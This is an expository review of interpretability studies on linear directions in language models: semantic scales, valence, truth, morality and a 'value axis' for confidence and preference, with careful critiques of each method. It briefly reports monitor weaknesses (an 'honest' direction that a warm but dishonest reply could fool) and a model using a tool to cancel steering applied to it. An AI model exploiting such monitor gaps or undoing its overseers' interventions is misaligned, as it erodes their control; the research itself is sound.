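To tell whether "moral" is distinct from "pleasant" or "kind", a researcher needs to compare directions for many scales. Kozlowski and colleagues built 28 such directions in the embedding matrices of three Gemma-3 models, with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The projections of 301 words onto these directions correlated with the survey ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale.

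In the survey, words that people rate as soft also tend to be rated as kind, so the two scales are correlated. Kozlowski and colleagues calculated this correlation for every pair of scales, once from the ratings and once from the projections. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the two sets of correlations agreed at 0.82, and at 0.73 when the projections came from every token in the vocabulary.

That agreement could come from the words alone, if soft things happen to be kind. So Kozlowski and colleagues also compared the directions themselves. Many pairs were almost perpendicular, with cosine similarities below 0.05, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, higher than unrelated directions would have in a space with this many dimensions. The cosine between two directions also had a correlation of 0.76 with the correlation between the same two scales in people's survey ratings.

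Because the scales overlap so much, three components accounted for 40–55% of the variance in the 28 projections in the Gemma models, compared with about 11% if the scales had been unrelated. In all three models, good–bad was the scale most closely related to the largest component. The other two components matched Osgood's remaining factors less closely. Instead of potency, one represented what Kozlowski and colleagues call "vibrancy", which ran from "plain" and "slow" to "spicy" and "fiery". The third corresponded roughly to activity. Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters showed similar but somewhat weaker patterns.

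The follow-up by Kozlowski and Boutyline used activations from partway through two Llama models instead of the embedding matrix, taking them at layer 8 of the smaller model and layer 40 of the larger. It covered all 360 words and 32 axes. Three components accounted for more than 70% of the variance in the words' projections onto the axes. In an analysis of the axis vectors, three components accounted for more than 45% of the variance in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger, compared with about 9% if the axes were perpendicular. The largest component again matched good–bad in the survey. The next two did not individually match the survey's components well, but all three together covered much the same space as the survey's three. Two Qwen models gave similar results.

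Good versus bad is the dimension of Osgood's scheme with the best support in language models, because it was the largest component in both studies, before and after the model had processed the word.

### Spillover between axes

If two axes overlap, moving a word along one also moves it along the other. Let f and g be two directions of length 1, and let w be a word's vector. Adding c units of f changes the word's score on g to

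(w + c·f)·g = w·g + c·(f·g)

If f and g have length 1, f·g is their cosine similarity. Suppose the beautiful–ugly and kind–cruel directions have a cosine of 0.25. Moving "winter" 4 units towards "beautiful" then raises its kindness score by 1. If the cosine were 0, its kindness score wouldn't change.

Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether shifting a word's vector along one scale's direction also changes the model's answers about that word on other scales. They shifted the vector in the embedding matrix by 35% of its length, then scaled the result back to the original length. They then asked the model, for example, whether it associated the word more with "kind" or with "cruel", using ten antonym pairs for each scale and both orders of the two options. The spillover from one scale to another rose with the cosine between their directions. In the smallest Gemma model, it was about 10 percentage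 points for the most closely aligned directions. The effects were smaller in the two larger models but followed the same pattern.

Kozlowski and Boutyline found the same relationship in the middle layers. They added the direction only at the positions of the word being rated, such as "piano" or "winter", and not where the model produces its answer. Any effect on the answer therefore had to come through the model's representation of that word, rather than from the direction directly making "kind" a more likely next word.

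The larger Llama model showed much less spillover than the smaller one, but steering was also about ten times weaker on the axis that Kozlowski and Boutyline were trying to change. They conclude that the larger model was harder to steer in general, not that its axes were more independent.

These results show that some unwanted side effects of steering are predictable, although researchers often treat them as random interference between directions packed into the same space. Before steering a model towards "kind", a researcher can compute the cosines between that direction and others to get a rough idea of what else will change.

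### Kindness or general goodness?

The same overlap affects readings. A direction labelled "kind" or "honest" may largely measure how good something is in general. To see how, split the direction d for kindness into a part along the good–bad direction e and a remainder r perpendicular to it, with all three of length 1. The score of a word x is then

x·d = cos θ · (x·e) + sin θ · (x·r)

where cos θ is the cosine similarity between d and e. With a cosine of 0.3, the weights are 0.3 on goodness and about 0.95 on the part specific to kindness, so goodness seems to matter little. But the result also depends on how much words differ along each direction. If the standard deviation of words is 4 along e and 1 along r, and the two are uncorrelated, goodness contributes a variance of (0.3 × 4)² = 1.44 and the specific part contributes 0.91. About 61% of the variation in "kindness" would then be variation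 in general goodness.

The numbers in this example are invented, but the follow-up study's results suggest the same mechanism. Three components accounted for over 70% of the variance in the words' scores, but well under 70% of the variance in the axis vectors. We would expect this if words differ most along the directions that the axes share.

People's ratings of kindness and goodness also overlap, so an axis that measured only goodness would still correlate with kindness ratings. A good match with those ratings therefore doesn't show that d measures kindness in particular. A better test would use words that people consider equally good but not equally kind. A researcher could also remove the good–bad part from d and check whether the remainder still predicts kindness.

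Kozlowski and colleagues see the overlap as part of what the words mean, and would object to treating it as contamination. People do associate softness with kindness, so a model that kept the two perpendicular would represent the words less faithfully. They draw on a 1986 argument by Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart, early neural network researchers, that overlapping representations let a network generalise automatically, applying what it learns about one concept to related ones.

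Their main evidence is that the match with human ratings falls by about 20% after whitening, which removes this overlap. This shows that the shared part helps predict the ratings, but not that the "kind" axis isolates kindness, since removing goodness from the axis should make it worse at predicting ratings that reflect goodness. Whitening also magnifies directions along which words barely differ, so added noise could explain some of the fall.

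Which view is right depends on what the direction is for. A measurement meant to reproduce how people rate words should include the overlap, but the overlap can cause errors when the aim is to catch a particular fault. For example, a dishonest but warm and polite reply might score well on an "honest" direction that mostly tracks goodness. Kozlowski and colleagues also see a possible benefit for safety. If properties such as kind–cruel and safe–unsafe share a few dimensions, those dimensions may be easier to find and monitor than many separate ones. But such a monitor would give only a general warning and wouldn't identify the particular fault.

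### How many pole words an axis needs

The words at the two ends of an axis, its pole words, also affect what it measures. Liu, Huang and colleagues (*Emo-H2A*, 2026) tested how many pole words an axis needs while building a robot whose face changes as a language model produces each token. They wanted directions for valence, arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (powerless to in control).

They took pole words from a lexicon in which people had rated thousands of English words on these three scales. For each scale, they kept the N most extreme single-token words at each end. They averaged the words' unembedding vectors at each end and subtracted one average from the other. In six models, they then projected 300 other words onto the resulting direction and compared the projections with human ratings, raising N from 10 to 80.

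With few words the axes were unstable. The correlations rose as Liu and colleagues added words, then levelled off at about 50 per pole. With 50 words, the rank correlations with human ratings were:

| Model | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
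| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.65 |

Valence was the most consistent across models. The smallest model had the highest valence score, so a larger model does not necessarily give a better axis.

Averaging explains much of the levelling off. If the words' incidental features are independent, their average over N words shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Going from 10 words to 50 cuts it by a factor of about 2.2, while going from 50 to 80 cuts it by a further factor of only about 1.3. Adding words also has a drawback in this set-up, because each new word is less extreme than those before it.

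The two Kozlowski studies used ten antonym pairs per axis, the bottom of the range that Liu and colleagues tested, so some of their weaker correlations may come from having too few words. The comparison is loose because the studies used different vectors and rating scales. Matched opposites such as "good" and "bad" also share many incidental features, which cancel when one is subtracted from the other, so ten pairs may define an axis better than ten unmatched words at each end.

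Using more words does not fix an axis if the words are badly chosen. One of Schramowski and colleagues' random sets of 64 verbs still gave a direction unrelated to people's moral judgements. For antonym pairs, a researcher can check whether the differences within the pairs point the same way, such as whether "good" minus "bad" is nearly parallel to "great" minus "awful". Cultural Cartography's *Juxtaposing "Anchor" Terms*, a tutorial on word vectors, quotes a finding by Boutyline and the sociologist Ethan Johnston that this check predicts an axis's accuracy better than other measures of reliability. The check can still miss a flaw that all the pairs share, such as a difference in formality.

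An axis built from single words can also respond to context when applied to activations. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-0.5B the same positive quotation after a description of either a good or a bad situation. On a scale from −1 to 1, the valence reading at the end of the sentence was 0.19 lower on average after the bad situation, where the quotation was sarcastic. The reading for the sarcastic quotation was close to that for an openly negative quotation in the same situation. The axis may have picked up the sarcasm, but the gloomy description alone could have lowered the reading.

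## Directions for the valence, truth and morality of text

Tigges and colleagues reported in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) that a text's sentiment lies along a direction in a model's intermediate layers. Marks and Tegmark reported the same for the truth of factual statements in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). These results left open whether a model's directions for pleasant, true and morally right are separate or largely the same. Later studies have built directions for several kinds of "good", compared them, and steered models along one to see whether readings along the others change.

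### An axis from nine emotions

Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, built a sentiment direction without using texts labelled positive or negative, the usual source of such directions. They wrote a short story for each of nine categories (anger, disgust, fear, sadness, amusement, joy, inspiration, tenderness and neutral) and had a language model paraphrase each story 50 times. They ran the paraphrases through Qwen3-4B, took the last token's activation at the second-to-last layer, and averaged these activations within each category. The valence axis is the first principal component of the nine averages, with its sign chosen so that joy scores positive.

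On SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences, projection onto this axis separated positive from negative sentences with an AUROC of 0.832. A logistic regression trained on 5,000 labelled sentences reached 0.837.

The method uses no polarity labels, but the choice of categories provides some of the same information. Four are unpleasant, four pleasant and one neutral, so valence is their most obvious difference. A different list could give a different direction, as happened with Schramowski and colleagues' verbs.

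Radwan and colleagues repeated the procedure in 14 models. The axes from different sizes of Qwen3 agreed almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.995, but the average across model families was only 0.585. In three older small models, they found no clear valence axis. Calling the axis "shared" is therefore accurate for the Qwen3 family but overstates the agreement among language models as a whole.

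Researchers had used scalp electrodes (EEG) to record the brain activity of 123 people watching 28 emotional film clips. A regression on these recordings predicted where each clip's written description fell on the Qwen3-4B axis, with a correlation of 0.80. Most of this correlation came from a few extreme clips. At the most informative electrode and frequency band, the correlation was 0.87 for the nine clips that showed anger, amusement or tenderness, and −0.02 for the other 19.

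A follow-up, *Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026), applied the recipe to models of images, sounds and EEG. The image axis correlated at 0.636 with people's valence ratings of 11,811 pictures, and the sound axis reached an average AUROC of 0.906. The EEG axis was close to chance, at 0.512, because joy and fear both scored positive, apparently because the nine averages differed most in arousal. Radwan replaced this axis with one trained on valence labels, which reached 0.720.

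Radwan also trained a small classifier on the text scores and applied it to the scores for the other kinds of input, with AUROCs of 0.961 for images, 0.764 for sounds and 0.828 for EEG. These figures measure how good each separately built axis is, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the examples, and a classifier with one slope and one intercept can only preserve a ranking or reverse it. Training the classifier on sounds instead of text gave the same 0.961 for images. The experiment shows that the method of building an axis also works for images and sounds, but not that anything learned from text transfers to them.

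### What remains after removing the axis

Radwan and colleagues tested how much of the sentiment information lies along the valence axis. A probe trained on the full activations of Qwen3-4B reached an AUROC of 0.909 on SST-2. After they removed the axis from the activations, a new probe trained on what was left reached 0.907.

The fall was tiny, but removing random directions had even less effect, so the axis carries some sentiment information. Nearly all of that information is also available elsewhere in the activations. A monitor that reads only this axis could work well, but deleting the axis would not remove sentiment from the activations.

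Radwan's follow-up seems to contradict this. Removing the axis at every layer reduced accuracy on SST-2 by 5.5 percentage points in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B, while removing random directions reduced it by less than one point. The main difference is that Radwan did not retrain the probe after removing the axis.

A probe trained before a direction is removed can fail afterwards even if the remaining activations still separate positive from negative texts. Suppose positive texts have the activation (6, 1) and negative texts (4, −1), and a probe adds the two entries and classifies a text as positive if the total is above 5. The totals are 7 and 3, so it classifies every text correctly. Removing the first entry leaves totals of 1 and −1. Both are below 5, so the old probe classifies every text as negative, and its accuracy on a balanced set falls to 50%. A new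 probe with a threshold of 0 would classify every text correctly.

Some of the drop in accuracy that Radwan found could come from a shift like this, because setting a projection to zero also removes its average. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell to 50.5%, about what a probe would get by giving every sentence the same label. Both experiments measured the accuracy of a probe, not of the model's own answers. When Radwan steered models along the axis as they wrote, the tone of the text changed in Llama and Mistral models but not in Qwen or Gemma models.

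### Positive, negative and intense

*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that language models process good and bad valence separately, at different depths. A single valence direction assumes instead that they are opposite ends of one scale. The experiment used sets of three prompts, such as "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today", the same sentence with "rejected", and a neutral sentence about receiving an email. Venkatesh copied activations from the good-news or bad-news prompt into the model's run on the neutral one, a method called activation patching, and measured how much the next-word probabilities moved towards words like "congratulations".

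In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the effect of bad news typically peaked 14–27% of the way through the layers, and the effect of good news 53–66% of the way through. Venkatesh suggests this may resemble the human tendency to react faster to threats, but also gives the simpler explanation that words like "rejected" and "failed" are distinctive enough to recognise without much context.

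The scoring also calls for caution because the positive words were strong ones such as "thrilled" and "fantastic", while the "negative" list consisted mostly of neutral words such as "okay", "noted" and "received". The score therefore measures warmth against indifference more than good against bad. The steering results also fit a single axis better than Venkatesh's conclusion suggests. Adding the good-news direction made the predicted reply to neutral prompts more positive in 92–100% of cases, and subtracting it made the reply more negative in 70–84%. The separate bad-news direction had weak or reversed effects.

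The EEG axis failed for a different reason, the overlap between valence and arousal. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, examined this overlap in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They asked each model to name the emotion in Reddit comments and kept the activations for correct answers. They trained a classifier to distinguish each pair of emotions and treated its accuracy as the distance between the two emotions. They then drew a map of the emotions that preserved these distances as well as possible.

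The map was roughly V-shaped, with neutral comments at the bottom, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other. It had this shape because strongly pleasant and unpleasant feelings both tend to be intense. In 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32, the map matched people's ratings of valence and arousal better than chance. The map for Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a similar shape. The models named the right emotion for only 14–21% of comments, so the maps describe a minority of fairly recognisable cases.

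Valence runs across the V, and intensity runs up it. The first principal component could be either, or a mixture, depending on which emotions a researcher includes. Choi and Weber also tried a method that measures distance along the curve instead of straight across. It ordered the emotions clearly better in one dimension, but gave almost no improvement with two or more. A straight valence axis is therefore a reasonable approximation if a second dimension is available for intensity.

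### Valence with the text held fixed

A valence signal in a model might affect only whether the model chooses pleasant or unpleasant words. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether valence also affects a model's choices when the words stay the same. They built a direction from the difference in means between first-person passages about four positive states, such as contentment and relief, and four negative ones, such as distress and dread. They then removed the ten directions along which neutral passages varied most.

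The experiment relies on the key-value cache, where a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that attention can use them later. It ran as follows:

1. Without steering, the model wrote short passages about being in two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2".
2. Berg and Kaiser fed the finished conversation back in and added the valence direction only while the model processed the turns about one zone.
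3. They switched steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

The text was identical in every condition, so only differences in the cache could cause the effect. In five of the seven open-weight models, more positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, and more negative steering made it less likely. When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone to avoid, the effect reversed. Random directions had much smaller effects, as did directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small and fast versus slow. In all seven models, the valence effect averaged over the "continue" and "avoid" questions was larger than that of any of 24 random directions, although in Qwen3-32B it came entirely from the "avoid" question.

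A further test by Berg and Kaiser suggests that the valence became a property of the zones rather than a memory of how the model felt in them. They rewrote the passages so that a person called Maya visited the zones. Steering during her visits changed the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits, with ratios of 0.99 to 1.08 in three models. It also changed the model's prediction for someone who had never been to either zone.

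Berg and Kaiser also compared versions of OLMo-2-32B from different stages of training. The effect on choice was nearly absent in the base model, small after training on example answers, and close to its final size after preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. But the valence directions were nearly parallel in all these versions. The base model already represented valence, and later training made its choices depend on it.

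In a separate experiment, OLMo-2-32B could use a tool to cancel steering. It did so on about 35% of turns under the strongest negative steering, compared with 4–5% under positive steering and about 7% under steering in random directions. Berg and Kaiser don't take these results as evidence of experience. Because the experiments used steering to induce valence, they don't show how much hidden valence ordinary text leaves behind.

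### Good and true

Lu, Song and Wang (2025) argue in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* that valence also shares a direction with truth, and they call this direction the Valence-Assent Axis. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", then took the first principal component of the activations just before its answer. At layer 28 of 48, this component explained 26.3% of the variance and correlated at 0.892 with the model's choice.

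Steering along the axis changed the model's opinions and also made it rate news headlines as more positive or negative. It changed choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana". It also changed the model's answers to factual questions and the reasons it gave for them. For example, when Lu and colleagues steered the model to accept that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that "i" comes before "h". Steering affected both opinions and headline ratings in all eight models they tested, which came from four families.

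Lu and colleagues base their claim that good and true share an axis mainly on correlations between scores. They built a second axis from the valence of single words and a third from true and false statements about alphabetical order. Scores on the original axis correlated at 0.964 with scores on the word axis and at 0.995 with scores on the alphabet axis. But the axes themselves were much less alike. The entries of the original axis correlated at 0.556 with those of the word axis and at 0.640 with those of the alphabet axis. For vectors like these, this correlation is close to cosine similarity. Across the eight models, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.68 for the word axis and from 0.38 to 0.80 for the alphabet axis.

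Two axes can have a cosine well below 1 and still give scores that correlate almost perfectly. Suppose the activations for the alphabet statements have a standard deviation of 10 along the truth axis, (1, 0), and 1 in the perpendicular direction. A second axis, (0.64, 0.77), has a cosine of 0.64 with the truth axis. A statement's score on this second axis is 0.64 times its first coordinate plus 0.77 times its second. These two terms have standard deviations of 6.4 and 0.77, so the first dominates, and scores on the two axes correlate at 0.99. A correlation near 1 may therefore mean only that the statements vary mostly along one line and that both axes point partly along it.

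The steering results have the same ambiguity, because spillover between two overlapping directions would produce similar effects.

"Assent" is a better name than "truth" for the axis in most of these models. In Qwen2.5-3B, scores in the alphabet task predicted the model's own answers with an AUROC of 0.999 but the correct answers with only 0.719. The largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, was an exception, with 0.938 for its own answers and 0.999 for the correct ones. Assent could also explain why the axis covers so many tasks, because "support", "positive" and "right" are all ways of accepting something. Gilg and colleagues' preference probe also separated true statements from false ones, although they trained it on choices between tasks.

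### Moral directions

Language models may represent morality along several directions. Moral foundations theory, from social psychology, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, often, liberty. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe for each of these six foundations in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. Each probe learned to tell 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral ones matched in length, structure and topic.

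The six probe directions for the moral foundations had an average cosine of 0.26 with one another, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral probes built in the same way for properties such as tense, formality and sentiment. The moral directions would be nearly parallel if the model represented only whether a text was about morality, and nearly perpendicular if it represented the foundations as unrelated. The result suggests that they share a component, but that most of each direction is not shared. When six directions of length 1 all have a cosine of c with one another, their largest shared component accounts for (1 + 5c)/6 of their total squared length, which is 38% for c = 0.26 and 17% for perpendicular directions.

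The matched neutral sentences matter a great deal here. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral concepts with a single shared set of neutral sentences, the average cosine rose to 0.53. Simple geometry predicts roughly this value. If aᵢ and aⱼ are the averages for two unrelated concepts and n is the average for the neutral set, all perpendicular and of equal length, then

cos(aᵢ − n, aⱼ − n) = ‖n‖² / (√2‖n‖ · √2‖n‖) = 1/2

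The two directions look related only because both subtract n. A moral cosine of 0.26 would therefore mean little without the matched design.

The common part of the moral probes may still not be moral. Moral sentences tend to be emotional, and only one of the six comparison probes was about sentiment, so the comparison can't show whether probes for several emotional topics would also share a direction. Reblitz-Richardson names such a test as the main missing control. The moral probes also contrast moral sentences with neutral ones, not right with wrong, so their common part could measure how morally charged a text is rather than whether it describes something good.

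In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They built a direction for each of five moral foundations by difference in means, then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with that foundation scored higher on its direction. They report that the directions are clearly separable and arise during pretraining, and that steering along them changes the models' moral judgements in predictable ways. They see this as evidence against theories that reduce all morality to harm.

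However, some of that separation comes from the choice of contrast. In one version, Yu and colleagues subtracted the average for the other foundations. If every foundation's average is a shared part s plus its own part uₖ, this subtraction cancels s. If the five foundations also have equal weight and their uₖ are perpendicular and equally long, any two of the resulting directions have a cosine of −0.25, however large s is. These directions can show that care differs from loyalty, but not how much the two have in common. Yu and colleagues also used violations of ordinary social norms as the contrast, which keeps s but gives all five directions the same negative set.

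### One good–bad axis or several?

If models had only one good–bad axis, moral goodness would affect their judgements of other qualities, and vice versa. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested this in *Value Entanglement* using moral, grammatical and economic value. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very wrong to very good, and made four versions of each with increasingly many grammatical errors. In a second set, they added an unrelated object at one of four price levels, such as a cheap or expensive watch on a nurse's wrist. People judged morality and grammar almost independently, with a correlation of only 0.05 between their ratings.

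In many models, the morality of an action affected ratings of grammar and estimates of price. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5-7B gave an average grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water. Its estimates of what the objects were worth correlated at 0.73 with how moral people judged the accompanying action to be, and at no more than 0.30 with the real prices. The effect on grammar appeared in most of the open-weight models, small and large, but not in the closed ones. The effect on price appeared in both groups. In GPT-5.4 nano, a closed model, the correlation with morality was 0.09 for grammar and 0.46 for price.

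Morality influenced the models' ratings of grammar and price, but grammar and price had little effect on their moral ratings, which closely matched people's. Cho and colleagues then computed a direction for each kind of value by difference in means and reversed the moral component of the activations at one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the correlation between estimated and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55 and also improved the grammar ratings. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, did not change.

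Separate but overlapping directions explain these results better than a single axis, because reversing a single axis should have damaged all three kinds of rating. The overlap would let moral content interfere with judgements about grammar and price. This explanation also fits the moderate similarities that Lu and colleagues found between their axes, and the retrained probe that performed almost as well without the valence axis. The size of the overlap varies with the model and the method.

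The correlation between scores on different directions also varies with the layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, Cho and colleagues found that sentences' scores on the moral and economic directions had a correlation of 0.37 at layer 9 and −0.80 at layer 17.

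## Directions for a model's own progress and preferences

Directions for valence, truth and morality describe the text a model is processing. When the model is solving a problem or choosing between tasks, it may also represent how well its own attempt is going or which task it favours. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) built a direction for progress, and Gilg and colleagues built one for preference. These two directions are easy to confuse because both readings could be high when a model works on an easy task of a kind it usually picks.

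### The hidden-criterion game

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the value of a situation is the reward the system can expect from that point on. Jiang and colleagues use "value" to mean the likelihood that a model's current strategy will achieve its goal. To find a direction for value in this sense in Qwen3-8B, they needed texts in which the chance of success changes at a known point, so they used a guessing game.

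The player must rewrite a series of paragraphs so that each meets a hidden criterion, such as containing a dash or naming a musical instrument. The player gets up to five attempts per paragraph and receives only +1 or −1 after each. The criterion stays the same throughout a game, so once the player discovers it, they succeed on the first attempt at every later paragraph. The researchers produced 300 games using 50 criteria.

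Suppose the criterion is a dash. In the first paragraph after the discovery, the player turns "I just ate a sandwich" into "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it". The value axis compares the tokens on either side of the point where the text meets the criterion:

v = average over games of (mean activation after that point − mean activation before it)

The reading for a new text is the average cosine similarity between its activations and v. On 25 new criteria, the axes from layers 21 and 22 separated the "after" tokens from the "before" tokens with an AUROC above 0.95, so the axis does not depend on the particular criteria used to build it.

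This test leaves some doubt about what the axis measures, because it repeats the contrast that produced the axis. The "after" tokens always come later in their paragraph, so a direction that tracked position would also score well. The player has also worked out the criterion before starting the paragraph, so success is likely on both sides of the dash. The contrast may therefore capture whether the player has done what was required more than whether it expects to. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may itself add spurious components.

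Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's turns in the style of Qwen3-8B, which did not play the games itself. The researchers did this because real games were noisy and they wanted to choose when the discovery happened. The activations come from Qwen processing the finished games.

Jiang and colleagues also used the unembedding matrix to see which tokens the axis makes more likely. They point to encouraging tokens among the top 30, such as the Chinese for "figure out a way" and "bonus points", but the two highest-ranked tokens mean "other problems" and "omission". The list is therefore weak evidence for calling the axis "value", and the case for that name depends on how the axis behaves outside the game.

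### Confidence and backtracking

The first tests outside the game used 455 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. After Qwen3-8B had attempted a problem, Jiang and colleagues asked, "Do you think your answer is correct?" The reading was higher on the reply "yes" than on "no". When they asked instead whether the answer was incorrect, the pattern reversed, which rules out the possibility that the axis only tracked agreement or the word "yes".

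Jiang and colleagues sampled 100 replies per problem and called the model confident if more than half of its yes-or-no replies were "yes". The average reading over the ten tokens before the reply already separated confident from unconfident cases with an AUROC above 0.75.

Readings also fell when the model was about to change course. Of 4,550 attempts at the problems, 1,584 contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Actually". These attempts had lower readings on average, even after controlling for length, and the reading dropped sharply just before the phrase.

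Steering Qwen3-8B along the axis changed the same behaviour. Adding the axis made the model answer "yes" more often when asked whether a partial solution would turn out correct, and less often when asked whether it would turn out incorrect. It also made the model backtrack less. Subtracting the axis had the opposite effects. On 225 programming problems, positive steering produced shorter programs with fewer comments, while negative steering produced longer ones with rambling explanations. Jiang and colleagues interpret the shorter programs as a sign of confidence, although brevity is only indirect evidence of it.

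Working programs had higher readings than altered versions of the same programs, with a Cohen's d of 1.05 when the lines were shuffled and 0.69 when the variable names were single letters. Versions with logical bugs or syntax errors were harder to distinguish from working programs. A program with single-letter names still works, so part of the reading seems to come from how orderly the code looks rather than whether it will succeed.

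*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that a model's stated confidence is more closely related to how committed the model is to an answer than to whether the answer is right. Even a reliable link between the value axis and stated confidence would therefore not make the axis a measure of success. The steering results for the axis fit this argument well, since a model more committed to its approach should backtrack less and explain less.

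### Similar signals in other models

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) found the same connection between confidence and backtracking in three models four times as large, with 32 billion parameters each (*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*). In about 87% of attempts, these models considered only one distinct answer, yet they proposed an answer about eight times on average before stopping.

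After each proposal, Cheng and colleagues had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They built a direction from the difference in means between 100 high-confidence and 100 low-confidence cases. They then added or subtracted this direction just after a proposal and measured the probability that the next word would be a backtracking word like "Wait". That probability differed by 0.59 to 0.74 between subtracting and adding the direction, depending on the model. A direction built from backtracking gave a difference of 0.56 to 0.81, so the confidence direction did about as well even though it was not built from backtracking.

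Steering along the backtracking direction changed stated confidence by only 0.6 to 1.2 points, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 for the confidence direction. Confidence therefore seems to influence whether a model backtracks, but the backtracking direction is not simply a confidence direction. When Cheng and colleagues kept steering towards confidence after a proposal partway through an attempt, the models went on to make about four fewer proposals and write about 1,300 fewer tokens, with little loss of accuracy.

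In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) found a related direction through training. They rewarded and punished several models for moves in a maze designed to have no emotional associations, then built one vector from rewarded paths and another from punished ones. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. Steering with the punishment vector made models backtrack excessively, refuse requests, express uncertainty and describe their own state negatively. These effects also appeared in models that had not trained on the maze, so they conclude that the axis already existed and that training made use of it. They call it "functional welfare", meaning how well the system is doing relative to its goals, and do not claim that the model experiences anything.

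Estimates of success can lie in a few neurons rather than along one axis through the whole residual stream. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found a small set of neurons that predict the expected value of a model's current state. These neurons often carried over to other datasets and to models fine-tuned from the same base. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses such information during reinforcement learning, predicting the expected reward from the model's own activations instead of running a separate large model.

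*ChainSearch* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering a model along a direction that tracks its progress improves its reasoning. The model had only 3 million parameters and was trained on a number puzzle, in which the player combines up to six numbers to reach a target and can go back after a wrong turn. Each intermediate state can be labelled exactly by whether the target is still reachable from it without going back. By the end of an attempt, probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. But steering did not consistently improve the model's reasoning, whether the direction came from a probe, from difference in means, or from optimising a vector to make correct answers more likely.

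*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports the same failure for seven ways of choosing a direction, though in small tests. One of the seven raised the reward during training but did no better than a random direction of the same size on 12 new tasks. These results are compatible with the value axis, because raising a model's estimate of its chances of success may change how confidently it proceeds without necessarily giving it a better solution.

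### Training a preference for a word

Jiang and colleagues next asked whether training a model to favour something also raises its reading on the value axis. They used direct preference optimisation to fine-tune 50 versions of Qwen3-8B, each to pick one particular word, such as "accordion", from a list of four or five. After training, the models picked their word in 88% of trials, up from 27%.

To read the axis, they placed each option in turn in the assistant's response and compared the readings. The preferred word had the highest reading in 21% of trials before training, close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. The rate rose for 44 of the 50 words. The training objective did not include the axis, so training on choices alone changed the reading. After training, the models nearly always chose their preferred word, but another word had the highest reading in almost two-thirds of trials,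 so the axis misses much of the preference.

The change also appeared in ordinary sentences, where the preferred word's reading rose about 25 times as much as those of control words. Jiang and colleagues then asked 20 of the models for programs whose variable names included the preferred word. These programs were shorter and had fewer comments than usual, which was also the effect of positive steering. Control words in the names had no such effect. In 11 models trained to avoid a word, using that word made the programs longer.

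The reading depended on whether the text was the assistant's or the user's. In ten of the models, the rate at which the preferred word ranked highest rose from 24.1% to 35.9% in the assistant's response, but only from 19.3% to 20.2% in the user's list of options. Steering an option's tokens in that list along the value axis did not make the original Qwen3-8B choose that option more often.

Jiang and colleagues also built a "boundary" axis from the same game, which gave different results. They took the activations for the paragraph that follows the first positive feedback and subtracted those for the paragraph before it, in which the player discovers the criterion. After preference training, the preferred word ranked highest on this axis more often in both positions. Steering an option in the user's list along the axis raised the rate of choosing that option from 37.7% to 44.1%. They suggest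 that the boundary axis represents how good something is in general, whereas the value axis represents the assistant's confidence in what it is doing.

In less controlled settings, the value axis is harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues took readings just before the model's reply to about 57,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. In the quarter with the highest readings, 33% of prompts asked the model to extract information from a supplied text, compared with none in the lowest quarter. Politically sensitive questions such as "is Taiwan China?" had some of the lowest readings, as did a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake*. Low confidence might explain these low readings, and so might the number of acceptable answers. The base model showed none of these patterns, so they seem to come from later training.

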